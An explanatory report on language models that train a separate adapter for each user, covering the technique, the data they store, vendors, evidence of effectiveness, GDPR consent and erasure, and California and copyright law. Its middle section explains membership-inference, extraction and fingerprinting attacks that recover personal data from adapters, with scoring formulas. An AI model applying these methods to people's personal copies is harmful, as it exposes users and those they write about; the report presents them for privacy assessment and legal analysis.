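# AI models that adapt their weights to each user: consent, erasure, audit and safety rollback

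## How a model is adapted to one user

A personalised language model is a text-generating AI system that a provider has adapted to one person. Providers usually do this by storing notes about the person and adding them to the input of a model that everyone shares. Some companies now go further and train the model on a customer's documents and conversations, then keep the changed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for that customer alone. Several want to do this continually, so that each person's model changes slightly every day.

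People can't read, correct and delete millions of weights the way they can a note. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives European users rights over their personal data, including in many cases a right to erasure, and the provider must work out how those rights apply once the data have shaped a model. Training on one person's text can also weaken the model's safeguards, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. Judging either issue requires knowing what the service makes from a user's data and where the copies end up.

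### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of that computation is multiplication by matrices, large tables whose numbers are the model's weights. To set the weights, a training program runs a passage through the model, measures the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and habits of style, but these are spread over so many weights that nobody can find a given fact in a single entry of a matrix.

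Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and they can use it again on one person's emails. The simplest form changes every weight, so each user needs a complete copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the complete copy. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the training program freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the model computes with W + BA instead of W. In practice, BA is also multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. The rank, r, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, under 1 percent as many. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect before training.

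All the B and A pairs across the model make up the adapter. The shared model is called the base model, and the base model running with a user's adapter is called a personal copy. To serve another user, the provider keeps the same base model in place and loads a different adapter. Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2024 and called it OPPU, for "one PEFT per user". PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. An adapter is usually trained, but a second network can also generate one directly from a user's text.

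Because B and A are thin, an adapter of rank 16 can change each matrix along only sixteen directions at once. Dan Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 2024 and found that LoRA learns less new material but also disturbs less of what the model could already do. That is often a good trade-off for a personal copy.

### Memory features

A memory feature does not change the model's weights. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* gives two examples: OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Software stores these details as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. If there is too much text to add, the software splits the stored documents into passages, converts each passage into a list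 of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the few passages closest in meaning to the question.

If a user mentions that their daughter is allergic to nuts, a memory feature stores this as a line of text and adds it to the prompt when the user asks for a recipe. If someone deletes the line, the next answer can't use it. A service that trains on the conversation makes tiny changes to a great many weights, so that recipes without nuts become more likely, but no line of text records the reason.

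A product can do both, and the word "memory" in an advertisement doesn't settle which one the buyer is getting.

### An example service

The worked examples from here on use the same invented service, an assistant that trains an adapter for each of its one million users every night. Its base model has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per weight.

The model has 32 layers, and the service attaches adapters to the attention part of each one, where the model computes how much each earlier token should count towards the present one. Attention uses four matrices. Two of them (query and output) measure 4,096 by 4,096, and two (key and value) measure 4,096 by 1,024. A rank-16 adapter needs 16 × (rows + columns) numbers for each matrix, which gives

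16 × (8,192 + 8,192 + 5,120 + 5,120) = 425,984 numbers per layer,

and 32 layers bring the total to 13,631,488. That is about 13.6 million numbers, or 27 megabytes (MB), per user. One million adapters fill 27 terabytes (TB), which is a modest rack of disks. One million full copies at 16 GB each would fill 16,000 TB.

Each night the service collects the day's source data: conversations, documents the user added, and feedback such as corrections and ratings. A model then turns these into synthetic training data, such as summaries, paraphrases, and questions with answers, because a model learns a fact more reliably from many phrasings than from one. The service continues training from the previous night's adapter and saves the result.

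The adapter is only a small part of what the service stores. The sizes below assume that the user exchanges 5,000 words a day with the assistant for a year, and that the service keeps five synthetic versions of every passage and the last 30 nightly checkpoints.

| Item | What it is | Size per user |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Conversations, documents, feedback | 11 MB |
| Synthetic training data | Text that a model wrote from the source data | 55 MB |
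| Adapter | The weights now in use | 27 MB |
| Checkpoints | Saved earlier states of the adapter | 818 MB |
| Optimiser state | Running averages that the training program needs in order to resume, two per trained weight | 109 MB |
| Caches | Copies of the adapter on the machines that answer requests, and stored intermediate results from recent conversations | Varies; over 1,000 MB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens |
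| Backups | Second copies of any of the above, on a separate schedule | Depends on the schedule |

That comes to about 1 GB per user, excluding caches and backups. The adapter now in use accounts for less than 3 percent of it, so a provider that deletes only that adapter leaves nearly everything in place. A search for the user's own words can also miss the synthetic data, which restate the user's affairs in sentences the user never wrote.

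The adapter is also more than twice as large as the year of text it was trained on. It may therefore be large enough to hold much of that text, though its size doesn't prove that the text can be recovered.

### What companies ship and what they announce

Engram comes closest to the example. Dan Biderman, the researcher who measured what LoRA learns and forgets, founded the company in 2025 with Jessy Lin and four others. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with two of the founders, Lin said that Engram trains a model for each team inside the workspaces where the team already keeps its documents, and makes heavy use of adapters. She named the note-taking company Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram is still developing its agents for large Notion workspaces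 and its models for finding precedents in a law firm's files, and the Microsoft 365 work is a pilot.

Models for individuals are a later prospect. Biderman told the interviewers that training a model for one person is as feasible as training one for a team, but that teams have collected more material over the years and are more disciplined about it. Phones and home computers would be useful targets "one day". Lin described a world where "everybody has their own model" as something the founders imagine.

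Engram's work also makes it harder to distinguish a cache from a set of weights. Sabri Eyuboglu, its chief technology officer, created a method called Cartridges with academic colleagues. According to AI Engineer, the method uses synthetic conversations about a collection of documents to train a compact attention cache, then reuses that cache for every later question. The base model's weights do not change, but the cache is trained and is no more readable than an adapter. An inventory that lists only "weights" would omit it.

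River AI sells training tools and lets its customers choose the data. The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn* reports that the company, which xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin started in April 2026, offers developers LoRA fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models with public weights. The service supports models with 35 billion to 1 trillion weights (SiliconANGLE, 2026). River also says it is building hardware to let personal AI run close to its owner, but this is still a plan.

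Other descriptions don't make clear whether a model's weights change for each user. Personal AI's *train your own small language model* advertises "personas" that the company says it trains individually, each with its own memory bank, but this wording doesn't show how much of the training changes weights. According to Hornstein, First Person Labs, a startup backed by the venture capital firm a16z, wants to go beyond the memory of ChatGPT and Claude Code, which could mean either a better memory feature or a copy of the model trained for each user.

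Biderman said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the large laboratories are all thinking about continual learning, but for now treat it as a product effort, secondary to their main goal of building one very capable general model. This is a competitor's view of their priorities. The example service is therefore more advanced than what is on the market, although its parts exist.

Training can also happen on the user's own machine. OpenJarvis, a framework from Stanford University, runs models locally, and its developers say it uses records of each interaction to automatically improve "weights, prompts, and agent behavior". Memory is the main constraint. The example's 16 GB base model is too big for most phones even before training, which needs additional memory, whereas a model of 0.6 billion weights needs only 1.2 GB. Local training also changes who holds the items in the table above. If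 nothing leaves the device, the company that wrote the software may hold none of them, in which case it can't delete them on request or inspect them for damage.

### Why change the weights at all

Retrieval is cheaper to build and far easier to undo, so companies that train instead need a reason. They most often cite the resources needed to reread a user's text. A year of the example user's text is roughly 2.4 million tokens. If the base model had to read all of it before answering, the intermediate results alone would take up more than 300 GB, about twenty times the size of the model. Retrieval avoids this by fetching a few passages, but the answer then depends on fetching the right ones. Biderman claims in the same interview that a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best general models use 100,000. This is a founder's figure for favourable cases. The problem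 with long contexts is real, though. a16z's *why we need continual learning*, an investor's essay, reports that agents, models that carry out long tasks step by step, often fail after 20 to 100 steps because their context fills up and they lose track of the task.

Another argument for training concerns knowledge that can't be looked up in any one document, such as how a team really makes decisions or what a person means by "soon". These patterns show up across thousands of messages, and training can in principle absorb them. The essayist Gwern argues in *guardian angel* that prompting a model with frozen weights will never produce a useful personal model. Engram's founders take a more moderate view. They expect notes and search tools to remain, and think the hard problem is deciding what belongs in the weights. Biderman concedes that many facts change all the time and are difficult to imprint.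 An outdated habit stored in 13.6 million numbers is harder to overwrite than an outdated note.

There is little public evidence that training on one person's data achieves any of this. In *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025), a researcher wore a camera to record daily life and fine-tuned a model on automatic summaries of the recordings. The model learned some basic facts about the researcher, but it got a birthday wrong and invented names for real people.

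Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues ran a much larger test in *From Retrieval to Weights* (September 2026), training a separate adapter for each of 150 people who had shared their Google search histories. The researchers downloaded the pages behind the links, cleaned them and translated the English ones into German, which gave them a collection of text that each person had presumably read. They trained a rank-16 adapter on each collection for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using a variant of LoRA called DoRA. The participants had also answered 36 four-option multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, and the team tested whether a person's adapter made the model answer as that person had. They ran every test with and without the adapter, and with and without retrieval of the five best-matching passages from the same collection.

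The adapters did learn from the text. On pages held back from training, a person's own adapter raised the probability the model gave the actual next token by about 46 percent on average (0.380 nats per token). Much of that gain was general, since an adapter also helped with other people's pages. But the weights carried something specific to the individual, because an adapter fitted its own person's unseen pages better than other people's by 0.107 nats per token, or about 11 percent.

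The model's top-scoring answer matched the participant's on 33.7 percent of questions without an adapter and 32.9 percent with one, a difference that chance could explain. Under a simpler scoring method, the match rose from 27.1 to 32.1 percent, but that method favours answers that are common phrases in any context, and the gain disappeared when Wigbels and colleagues corrected for this. The adapters added general knowledge instead. They moved the model towards the correct option on questions the participant had got right, and away from the participant's particular mistake on questions the participant had got wrong. Adding retrieval made almost no further difference.

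One possible explanation is that people look things up without remembering them, so a search history overstates what someone knows. Wigbels and colleagues offer this tentatively because they can't use their data to distinguish it from the simpler explanation that more web text helps with some quiz questions, no matter who has read it. In an earlier study, the same group gave a larger model the search histories of 316 people through retrieval alone, and the model matched those people's answers more often than chance.

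The example service could still work. Its base model is thirteen times larger than the study's, it trains on what users write as well as what they read, and its users want help with their own affairs, which a shared quiz of general knowledge hardly covers. The study's participants were also mostly young, female and highly educated. But the study shows that an adapter can absorb enough of one person's reading to be told apart from other people's adapters without bringing the model any closer to answering as that person would. Sales material tends to treat these two effects as the same.

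## Deciding whether the weights are personal data

The GDPR's right to erasure covers only personal data, so a deletion request can cover an adapter's weights only if they are personal data. Otherwise, the provider may delete the conversations and keep the weights trained on them.

In the example service, an adapter's weights are almost certainly personal data about its user, because the service files each adapter under an account and knows whose account it is. The question is harder for an adapter that someone has separated from its account, and for the relatives, colleagues and clients who appear in the user's messages. In both cases, the answer depends on what a person with access to the weights could find out.

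### The definition and the identifiability test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural ...". Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) or someone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used". That likelihood depends on factors including cost, time and available technology.

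The main recent judgment on both requirements is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It labelled each comment with a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the database that matched codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them. EU institutions have their own data protection regulation, but the Court interprets its definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

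The Court held that information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. An adapter qualifies by its purpose and effect alone, because the provider trains it to serve one user and it changes the answers that user gets. This holds even for very small amounts of data. LINEUP, a method from *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), replaces each user's adapter with a code of eight numbers. A service that uses those numbers to shape a known person's answers is still using information about that person, even though nobody could recover a conversation from them. The paper says that the codes need access controls and privacy safeguards.

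On identifiability, the Court rejected the Supervisor's view that coded data are personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which held the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it couldn't undo the coding or identify the authors another way, such as by cross-checking. This reasoning is usually called the relative approach, as in Chiara (2025), *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. Under it, the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

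In the example service, the account database links each adapter file to a user, so renaming the files with random numbers doesn't change their status for a provider that can look the numbers up. A cloud company that stores the files without the database is closer to Deloitte's position, but if it also has the base model, it can run the personal copy and ask for the user's name and employer. If the company could realistically do this, and it works, the adapter may be personal data for the company too. Even if the cloud company can't identify users, the provider still has to tell them who will receive their data, because the Court judged that duty from the controller's point of view at the moment of collection.

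The European Commission wants to write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would amend Article 4(1) so that information is not personal for an entity that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The EU's data protection authorities advised against the change in February 2026. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt a new one. The Commission's wording could help the cloud company, but it would make little difference to the example service, because the provider can identify its users from its account database.

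### When a model counts as anonymous

A provider might respond to an erasure request by deleting the account record and keeping the adapter for research, with no name attached. That is lawful only if the adapter has become anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this question at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data cannot be presumed anonymous.

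They rule out anonymity for models designed to provide personal data about the people in the training data. Their examples include a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. The example service fits the second description, since users add their documents so that the copy can answer from them.

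For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions. Taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used, both of these must be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The conditions must hold for every data subject, so meeting them on average isn't enough. If a thousand people appear in a user's emails and the adapter reveals one of them, the adapter is not anonymous. The EDPB does not give a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

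The assessment also has to consider people with direct access to the weights. A filter that blocks phone numbers in answers may help with the query condition, but it doesn't protect against someone who copies the file. Tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the provider tried. If the provider can't document effective measures, the authority may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

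The EDPB would like the documentation to include the ratio of training data to parameters. This ratio looks bad for the example service. A year's source data gives the adapter less than one token for every five parameters, whereas a base model with 8 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens of training text would have a thousand tokens for each parameter.

The Opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind the courts. It predates EDPS v SRB, but the two are fairly compatible. The account link matters because of the Court's test, and the EDPB's conditions become important once that link is gone.

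### The argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB adopted its Opinion, a German regulator, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, had reached a very different conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. On this view, people could ask for the erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they would have no such right over the model. The Danish authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

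A tokeniser splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns which fragments tend to follow which. The Hamburg Commissioner argues that no fragment carries information about a woman called Mia Müller, and that the learned relationships reflect patterns of language. The Commissioner contrasts the fragments with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data because they have a targeted link to a person or to something that person owns.

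An adapter filed under an account has such a link. In the Commissioner's example, a library card that displays only digits can still be personal data for anyone with access to the library's database, even though the digits contain no information about the reader. An adapter is a much longer string of numbers that a similar database links to a user.

The Hamburg Commissioner also argues that training dissolves individual texts into general patterns drawn from the training data as a whole. A base model's training data comes from a great many people, but an adapter's is one person's correspondence, so the general patterns in it are that person's habits, contacts and concerns. The Danish comparison to a statistical report fails for the same reason, because a report on a single person doesn't combine data from different people. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), freezing the base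 model forces the adapter to capture what is new in the local data. The study of 150 search histories described earlier is consistent with this, since each adapter fitted its own person's unseen pages better than other people's.

The rest of the Commissioner's argument concerns the effort needed to extract personal data from a model. The Commissioner concedes that researchers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, including information about people, but doubts that this proves storage in the legal sense. Such attacks take expertise and time. Attackers also need the original training data to check whether the output reproduces it or is made up, and they may be breaking German law.

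Whether weights are personal data is contestable even for shared models. In an experiment reported in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the open model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses from the Enron emails, which are part of the model's training data. The prompts required no skill, but the researchers needed the training data to check the addresses. The Commissioner would expect this, because a model asked for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

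The point about effort fails for a personal copy, because neither the user nor the provider needs to attack the model to extract personal data. The user routinely asks the copy about their own life and usually knows whether the answer is right, and the provider can compare the answer with the source data. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, proposes a more flexible test that treats the prompt as the means of identification. The result depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application. With a personal assistant, users are likely to do so, since they subscribe in order to type such prompts.

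Relying on the Hamburg paper would be of limited help to a provider, because the Commissioner still requires a legal basis for fine-tuning on personal data and expects organisations that do it to be able to fulfil people's rights.

### What attacks recover from an adapter

The account link identifies the user, but not other people the user mentioned, such as a colleague they complained about. If the colleague asks for erasure, or if the provider has deleted the account record, the provider needs to know what personal information the weights reveal. Researchers measure this mainly with membership inference and training-data extraction.

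Membership inference estimates whether a given record was in the training data. A model usually predicts text it has trained on a little better than similar text it hasn't seen. The attacker therefore computes the loss on the record, which is the average of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Low loss suggests membership, but some sentences are easy for any model to predict. Subtracting the loss from that of the base model corrects for this:

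score(*x*) = loss of the base model on *x* − loss of the personal copy on *x*

The attacker guesses that *x* was in the training data if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose *x* is "Anna's biopsy is on 9 May", and its loss falls from 4.1 in the base model to 2.6 in the personal copy, so the score is 1.5. If the same sentence with other names and dates scores about 0.4, the user probably wrote about Anna's biopsy.

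Researchers summarise an attack's success as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen attacks on adapters they had trained for three open models, using news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. The attacker had the adapter and the base model but knew nothing about the training data. For Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78 after three passes through the data, and close to 1 after ten. Using the base model for comparison improved most of the attacks. Adapters are particularly vulnerable to this comparison because they can't run without their base model, and anyone can download a base model with public weights.

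When Ran and colleagues attached the adapter only to the attention matrices, as the example service does, the best attack result on news articles fell from 0.77 to 0.60. At 0.60, an attacker can't conclude much about any single message. But the service also trains on five rewritten versions of every passage. This may act somewhat like extra training passes, which made the attacks more successful in this study.

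An attacker does better if they can train a comparison adapter on different text from the same source. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on adapters for Pythia 1B, a small open model. The average AUC was 0.93 for text unlike the base model's own training data and 1.00 for text that resembled it. With only the base model for comparison, the figures were 0.66 and 0.94. Few outsiders could get more of the same person's email, but the provider could, and so could someone who broke into the user's mailbox.

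Marek and colleagues also tested a defence called differential privacy, which adds noise during training. It guarantees that for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[training on *D* gives a result in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a result in *S*] + δ,

where δ is a small allowance for failure. The smaller ε is, the less any one record can matter. At ε = 8, the strong attacker's AUC fell to 0.64 and 0.71, and at ε = 0.1 to 0.58 and 0.52. The guarantee at ε = 8 is loose, since *e*^8 is about 3,000, whereas *e*^0.1 is about 1.1. For a personal copy there is also a difficulty that no choice of ε removes. Protecting single records can hide one message about Anna, but it won't hide a colleague who turns up in hundreds of them. And a guarantee strong enough to hide the user's entire history would stop the adapter from learning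 anything about the user.

Extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker gets the text itself. One definition counts a string as extractable with *k* tokens of context if some prompt of *k* tokens makes the model continue with exactly that string when it always picks the most likely next token. Researchers also plant secrets in the training data and measure their exposure. The attacker ranks a list of candidate secrets from most to least likely under the model. The exposure is log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret). With 1,024 candidates, a true secret ranked first has an exposure of 10, and one ranked 512th has an exposure of 1.

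The results for adapters conflict. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA resisted extraction of planted strings even without differential privacy. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) also found significantly less memorisation with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), attacks on models given 20 passes of LoRA training on personal identifiers recovered about as much as attacks on models fine-tuned without LoRA. Heavy repetition could plausibly explain the difference. If so, a client's phone number that the user pastes in every week is at much greater risk than a one-off remark about a colleague, which may leave nothing extractable.

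An adapter can also reveal the subject area of its training data without reproducing any of the text. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on 18 public datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories, then gave each adapter 200 neutral requests, such as "Describe your morning routine". Using only the answers, a classifier identified the subject area of 64 percent of adapters trained on datasets it had never seen, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Using summary statistics of the weights instead gave 42 percent, which may be chance given how few datasets there were.

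Rane's other test is more relevant to an adapter stored without a name. After learning from one adapter per dataset, the classifier could tell which dataset a second adapter came from in 94 to 100 percent of cases. It did about as well when the two adapters had trained on separately drawn samples, most of which barely overlapped. The test covered only 18 public datasets, so the figures don't carry over directly to a service with a million users. Still, anyone who holds an old backup of a user's adapter labeled with their name may be able to match it to a newer, unlabeled one. A provider that wants to keep adapters after deleting the accounts would have to test for this before calling them anonymous.

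### California law and the copyright cases

California settled part of this argument in 2024 with AB 1008, which amended its privacy statute so that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This is close to the EDPB's query condition, but a Californian user doesn't have to argue that weights can hold information. The wording covers systems, and an adapter outputs nothing on its own, so it makes sense to examine the personal copy as a whole. An adapter that affects only the tone of the answers might fall outside this wording. It would probably still count, because the statute also covers information that a business could reasonably link to a particular consumer, and inferences it draws to build a profile of that consumer's preferences.

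In copyright law, courts have disagreed on the related question of whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held on 4 November 2025 that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, which simple prompts had reproduced, and that the weights therefore contained reproductions of them. Both were first-instance rulings. OpenAI could appeal against the Munich judgment, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the status of the weights.

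The Munich court's reasoning counts against the Hamburg Commissioner's position, since the court found particular texts in weights built from the same sort of token statistics. The London ruling is of limited use to a provider of personal copies because it concerns copyright. Copyright protects the expression of a work, so a court has to decide whether the weights contain that expression. Under data protection law, the test is whether the weights hold information that relates to an identifiable person, and a provider can hold such information without being able to reproduce any sentence the person wrote.

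## Getting valid consent for training on one person's data

An adapter stored under a user's account is personal data, and so are the conversations used to train it. The provider therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to collect the conversations, train on them, and store and run the adapter. Three of the six bases are realistic for a commercial assistant: the user's consent, necessity for a contract with the user, and legitimate interests. The choice affects what the provider has to prove and what happens when a user changes their mind.

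The CJEU (2023) considered all three in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta linking people's Facebook accounts to data from its other services and from outside websites and apps.

### Choosing a legal basis

A provider may process data without consent if this is necessary to perform a contract with the user. The CJEU requires the processing to be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. Mentioning the processing in the contract doesn't make it necessary. If the contract covers several services that could run separately, each needs its own assessment. The judges thought Facebook could offer its social network without personalised content, so personalisation didn't appear to qualify, but they left the German court to verify this.

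In *Contract as Legal Ground*, a law firm's commentary, Craddock objects that the judges gave no obvious reason for considering a non-personalised Facebook workable, and fears that regulators will now second-guess even companies that built their service around personalisation from the start. The example service was built this way, and its provider can argue that people subscribe because the assistant learns about them. But if they are paying for an assistant that knows their affairs, a memory feature is a less intrusive way to provide that, and there is little evidence that training works better. If the provider instead defines the product as "a model trained on your data", training is indispensable only because of how the provider worded the contract. Contract is therefore a risky legal basis for nightly training, and a hopeless one for improving the shared model. A user who changes their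 mind would have to cancel the contract, or the part that covers training.

To rely on legitimate interests, the provider must have such an interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's interests and rights must not override it. The CJEU accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify Meta's processing, given its scale, its impact on users and the fact that they couldn't reasonably expect it. The example service doesn't track people across the web, and a clear notice would change what its users expect. But people tell an assistant things they would never post. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interests to train its AI on adults' public posts, but training on private conversations is harder to justify. A user who changes their mind can object on grounds relating to their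 own situation, and the provider must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the provider must be able to prove it. The CJEU held that even a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but users must be free to refuse any processing that isn't necessary for the contract without giving up the service altogether. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". For the example service, the alternative would be the same assistant running on the base model, perhaps with a memory feature.

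Under Article 7(3), a user may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If one tap turns training on, the provider can't make people email its privacy department to turn it off. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but storing the adapter and answering with it are also processing that depends on the same consent. The provider therefore has to stop loading the adapter as well as cancel future training, which is easy because the base model works without it. It also has to address the stored files, since withdrawal can be a ground for erasing them. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent rule out switching to another legal basis to continue the processing.

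### Why nightly training strains consent

A user who uploads one file can see what they are agreeing to. Consent to nightly training covers conversations they haven't had yet.

Suppose a user turns training on to get emails drafted in their own style. Over the winter they mention sleeping badly, ask about the side effects of a drug and write several apologies for missed deadlines. The user's copy of the model may start to treat them as depressed, although no message contains the word, and it may be wrong. The EDPB notes that personal data extracted from a model can be inaccurate because they may be statistical inferences.

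The purposes can widen too. A copy that began by drafting emails may later choose which messages the user sees first, or advise on a job offer. Consent is for specific purposes, so the provider should ask for it again before adding a new one. The EDPB's 2024 Opinion on AI models is little help here because, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, it excludes both the compatibility of purposes and special categories of data.

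Those special categories, listed in Article 9, include data that reveal a person's health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex life. The GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. There is no exception for contracts or legitimate interests, so in practice a commercial assistant needs explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if the service didn't ask for the data. The CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The example service collects each day's conversations as a block, so one question about insulin could make the prohibition apply to the whole day's conversations.

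Using a classifier to remove health and political passages before training would help, but the classifier has to process those passages to find them. The remaining messages can also reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, messages about sleep sent over a winter can reveal a health condition that no single message does. The provider will need explicit consent in any case, so it gains little by choosing another legal basis for the rest of the user's text.

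The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. But if a model changes every night, it makes sense to ask the user again every few months, once they have had a chance to see what their copy has learned.

### Three permissions that companies bundle

A request to "use your data to improve your experience" can cover training the user's own copy, improving the shared model and keeping source data for later retraining. A user could reasonably accept one of these and refuse the others.

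Training a user's own copy of the model changes only an adapter, which the provider can unload. Training the shared model on the user's text changes weights used for everyone. Other people's prompts might then bring out some of that text, and the provider can't undo the training by deleting one user's file. Keeping the source data leaves a readable archive that a hacker could steal or a buyer could acquire, but without it the provider can't retrain the user's copy with one conversation left out. A user who refuses storage may later have to choose between losing the whole copy and relying on less certain methods of unlearning.

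Recital 43 presumes that consent isn't free if people can't consent separately to different operations where separate consent would be appropriate. The CJEU applied this to Meta, which had to let users consent separately to the use of data about their activity on Facebook and data from outside it. The same reasoning applies to the three permissions here.

The large chatbot companies mostly ask for consent to train a shared model, often with a switch that is already on. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with the switch preset to "on". Anyone who agreed also had to accept storage for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refused. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", separate from its memory settings. In Google's Gemini, the 2025 "Keep Activity" setting tied training to chat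 history, so people who opted out of training generally lost their chat history too.

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Its August 2025 privacy policy authorised the company to use the information it collected, including chats, to train models, tailor advertising and infer users' preferences, according to ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Privacy Policy*.

A setting that is on by default doesn't produce consent under the GDPR, because Recital 32 excludes pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. A company that uses one in Europe needs another legal basis, most likely legitimate interests. Legitimate interests won't be enough for the health and political data in users' chats.

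### People the user writes about

A user can't consent on behalf of a colleague or a sister, so the provider needs a separate legal basis for training on what the user writes about them. The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household" activity, such as telling an assistant about a family quarrel, but under Recital 18 it still applies to companies that provide the means for that activity. The exemption also doesn't cover a user who adds client emails for work. If training happens entirely on the user's device and nothing reaches the provider, the provider may not be a controller, which is a strong legal argument for local training.

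For other people mentioned in the user's data, such as colleagues, the provider has to rely on legitimate interests because it has no contract with them. It can argue that people expect others to mention them in correspondence, and that only one user can query the personalised copy of the model. This argument is fairly convincing for a message such as "Tom is bringing the slides", less convincing for a year of complaints about Tom, and much weaker if the text also goes into the shared model. Under Article 14, the provider must also inform these people unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In that case, it must protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public.

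Legitimate interests don't cover a sentence like "Anna's biopsy is on 9 May". The CJEU held that Article 9 protects sensitive information about anyone, whether or not they use the service. The exception for data manifestly made public applies only to what the person chose to publish themselves. Anna hasn't consented and no other exception fits well, so on a strict reading the provider can't lawfully train on that sentence. Regulators may hesitate to go that far, because the same reading would make it hard for an email company to store the sentence. But storing a message for its recipient is different from training a model that can answer questions about Anna. The cautious approach is to remove other people's sensitive details before training, though a filter will miss some.

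### Children

When an online service relies on consent, Article 8 lets children give it themselves from age 16, and member states may lower this to 13. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the provider must make reasonable efforts to verify this. Using another legal basis doesn't easily avoid the problem, because the CJEU noted that children merit specific protection, particularly when companies use their data to create personality or user profiles. An adapter trained on a teenager's conversations is close to such a profile.

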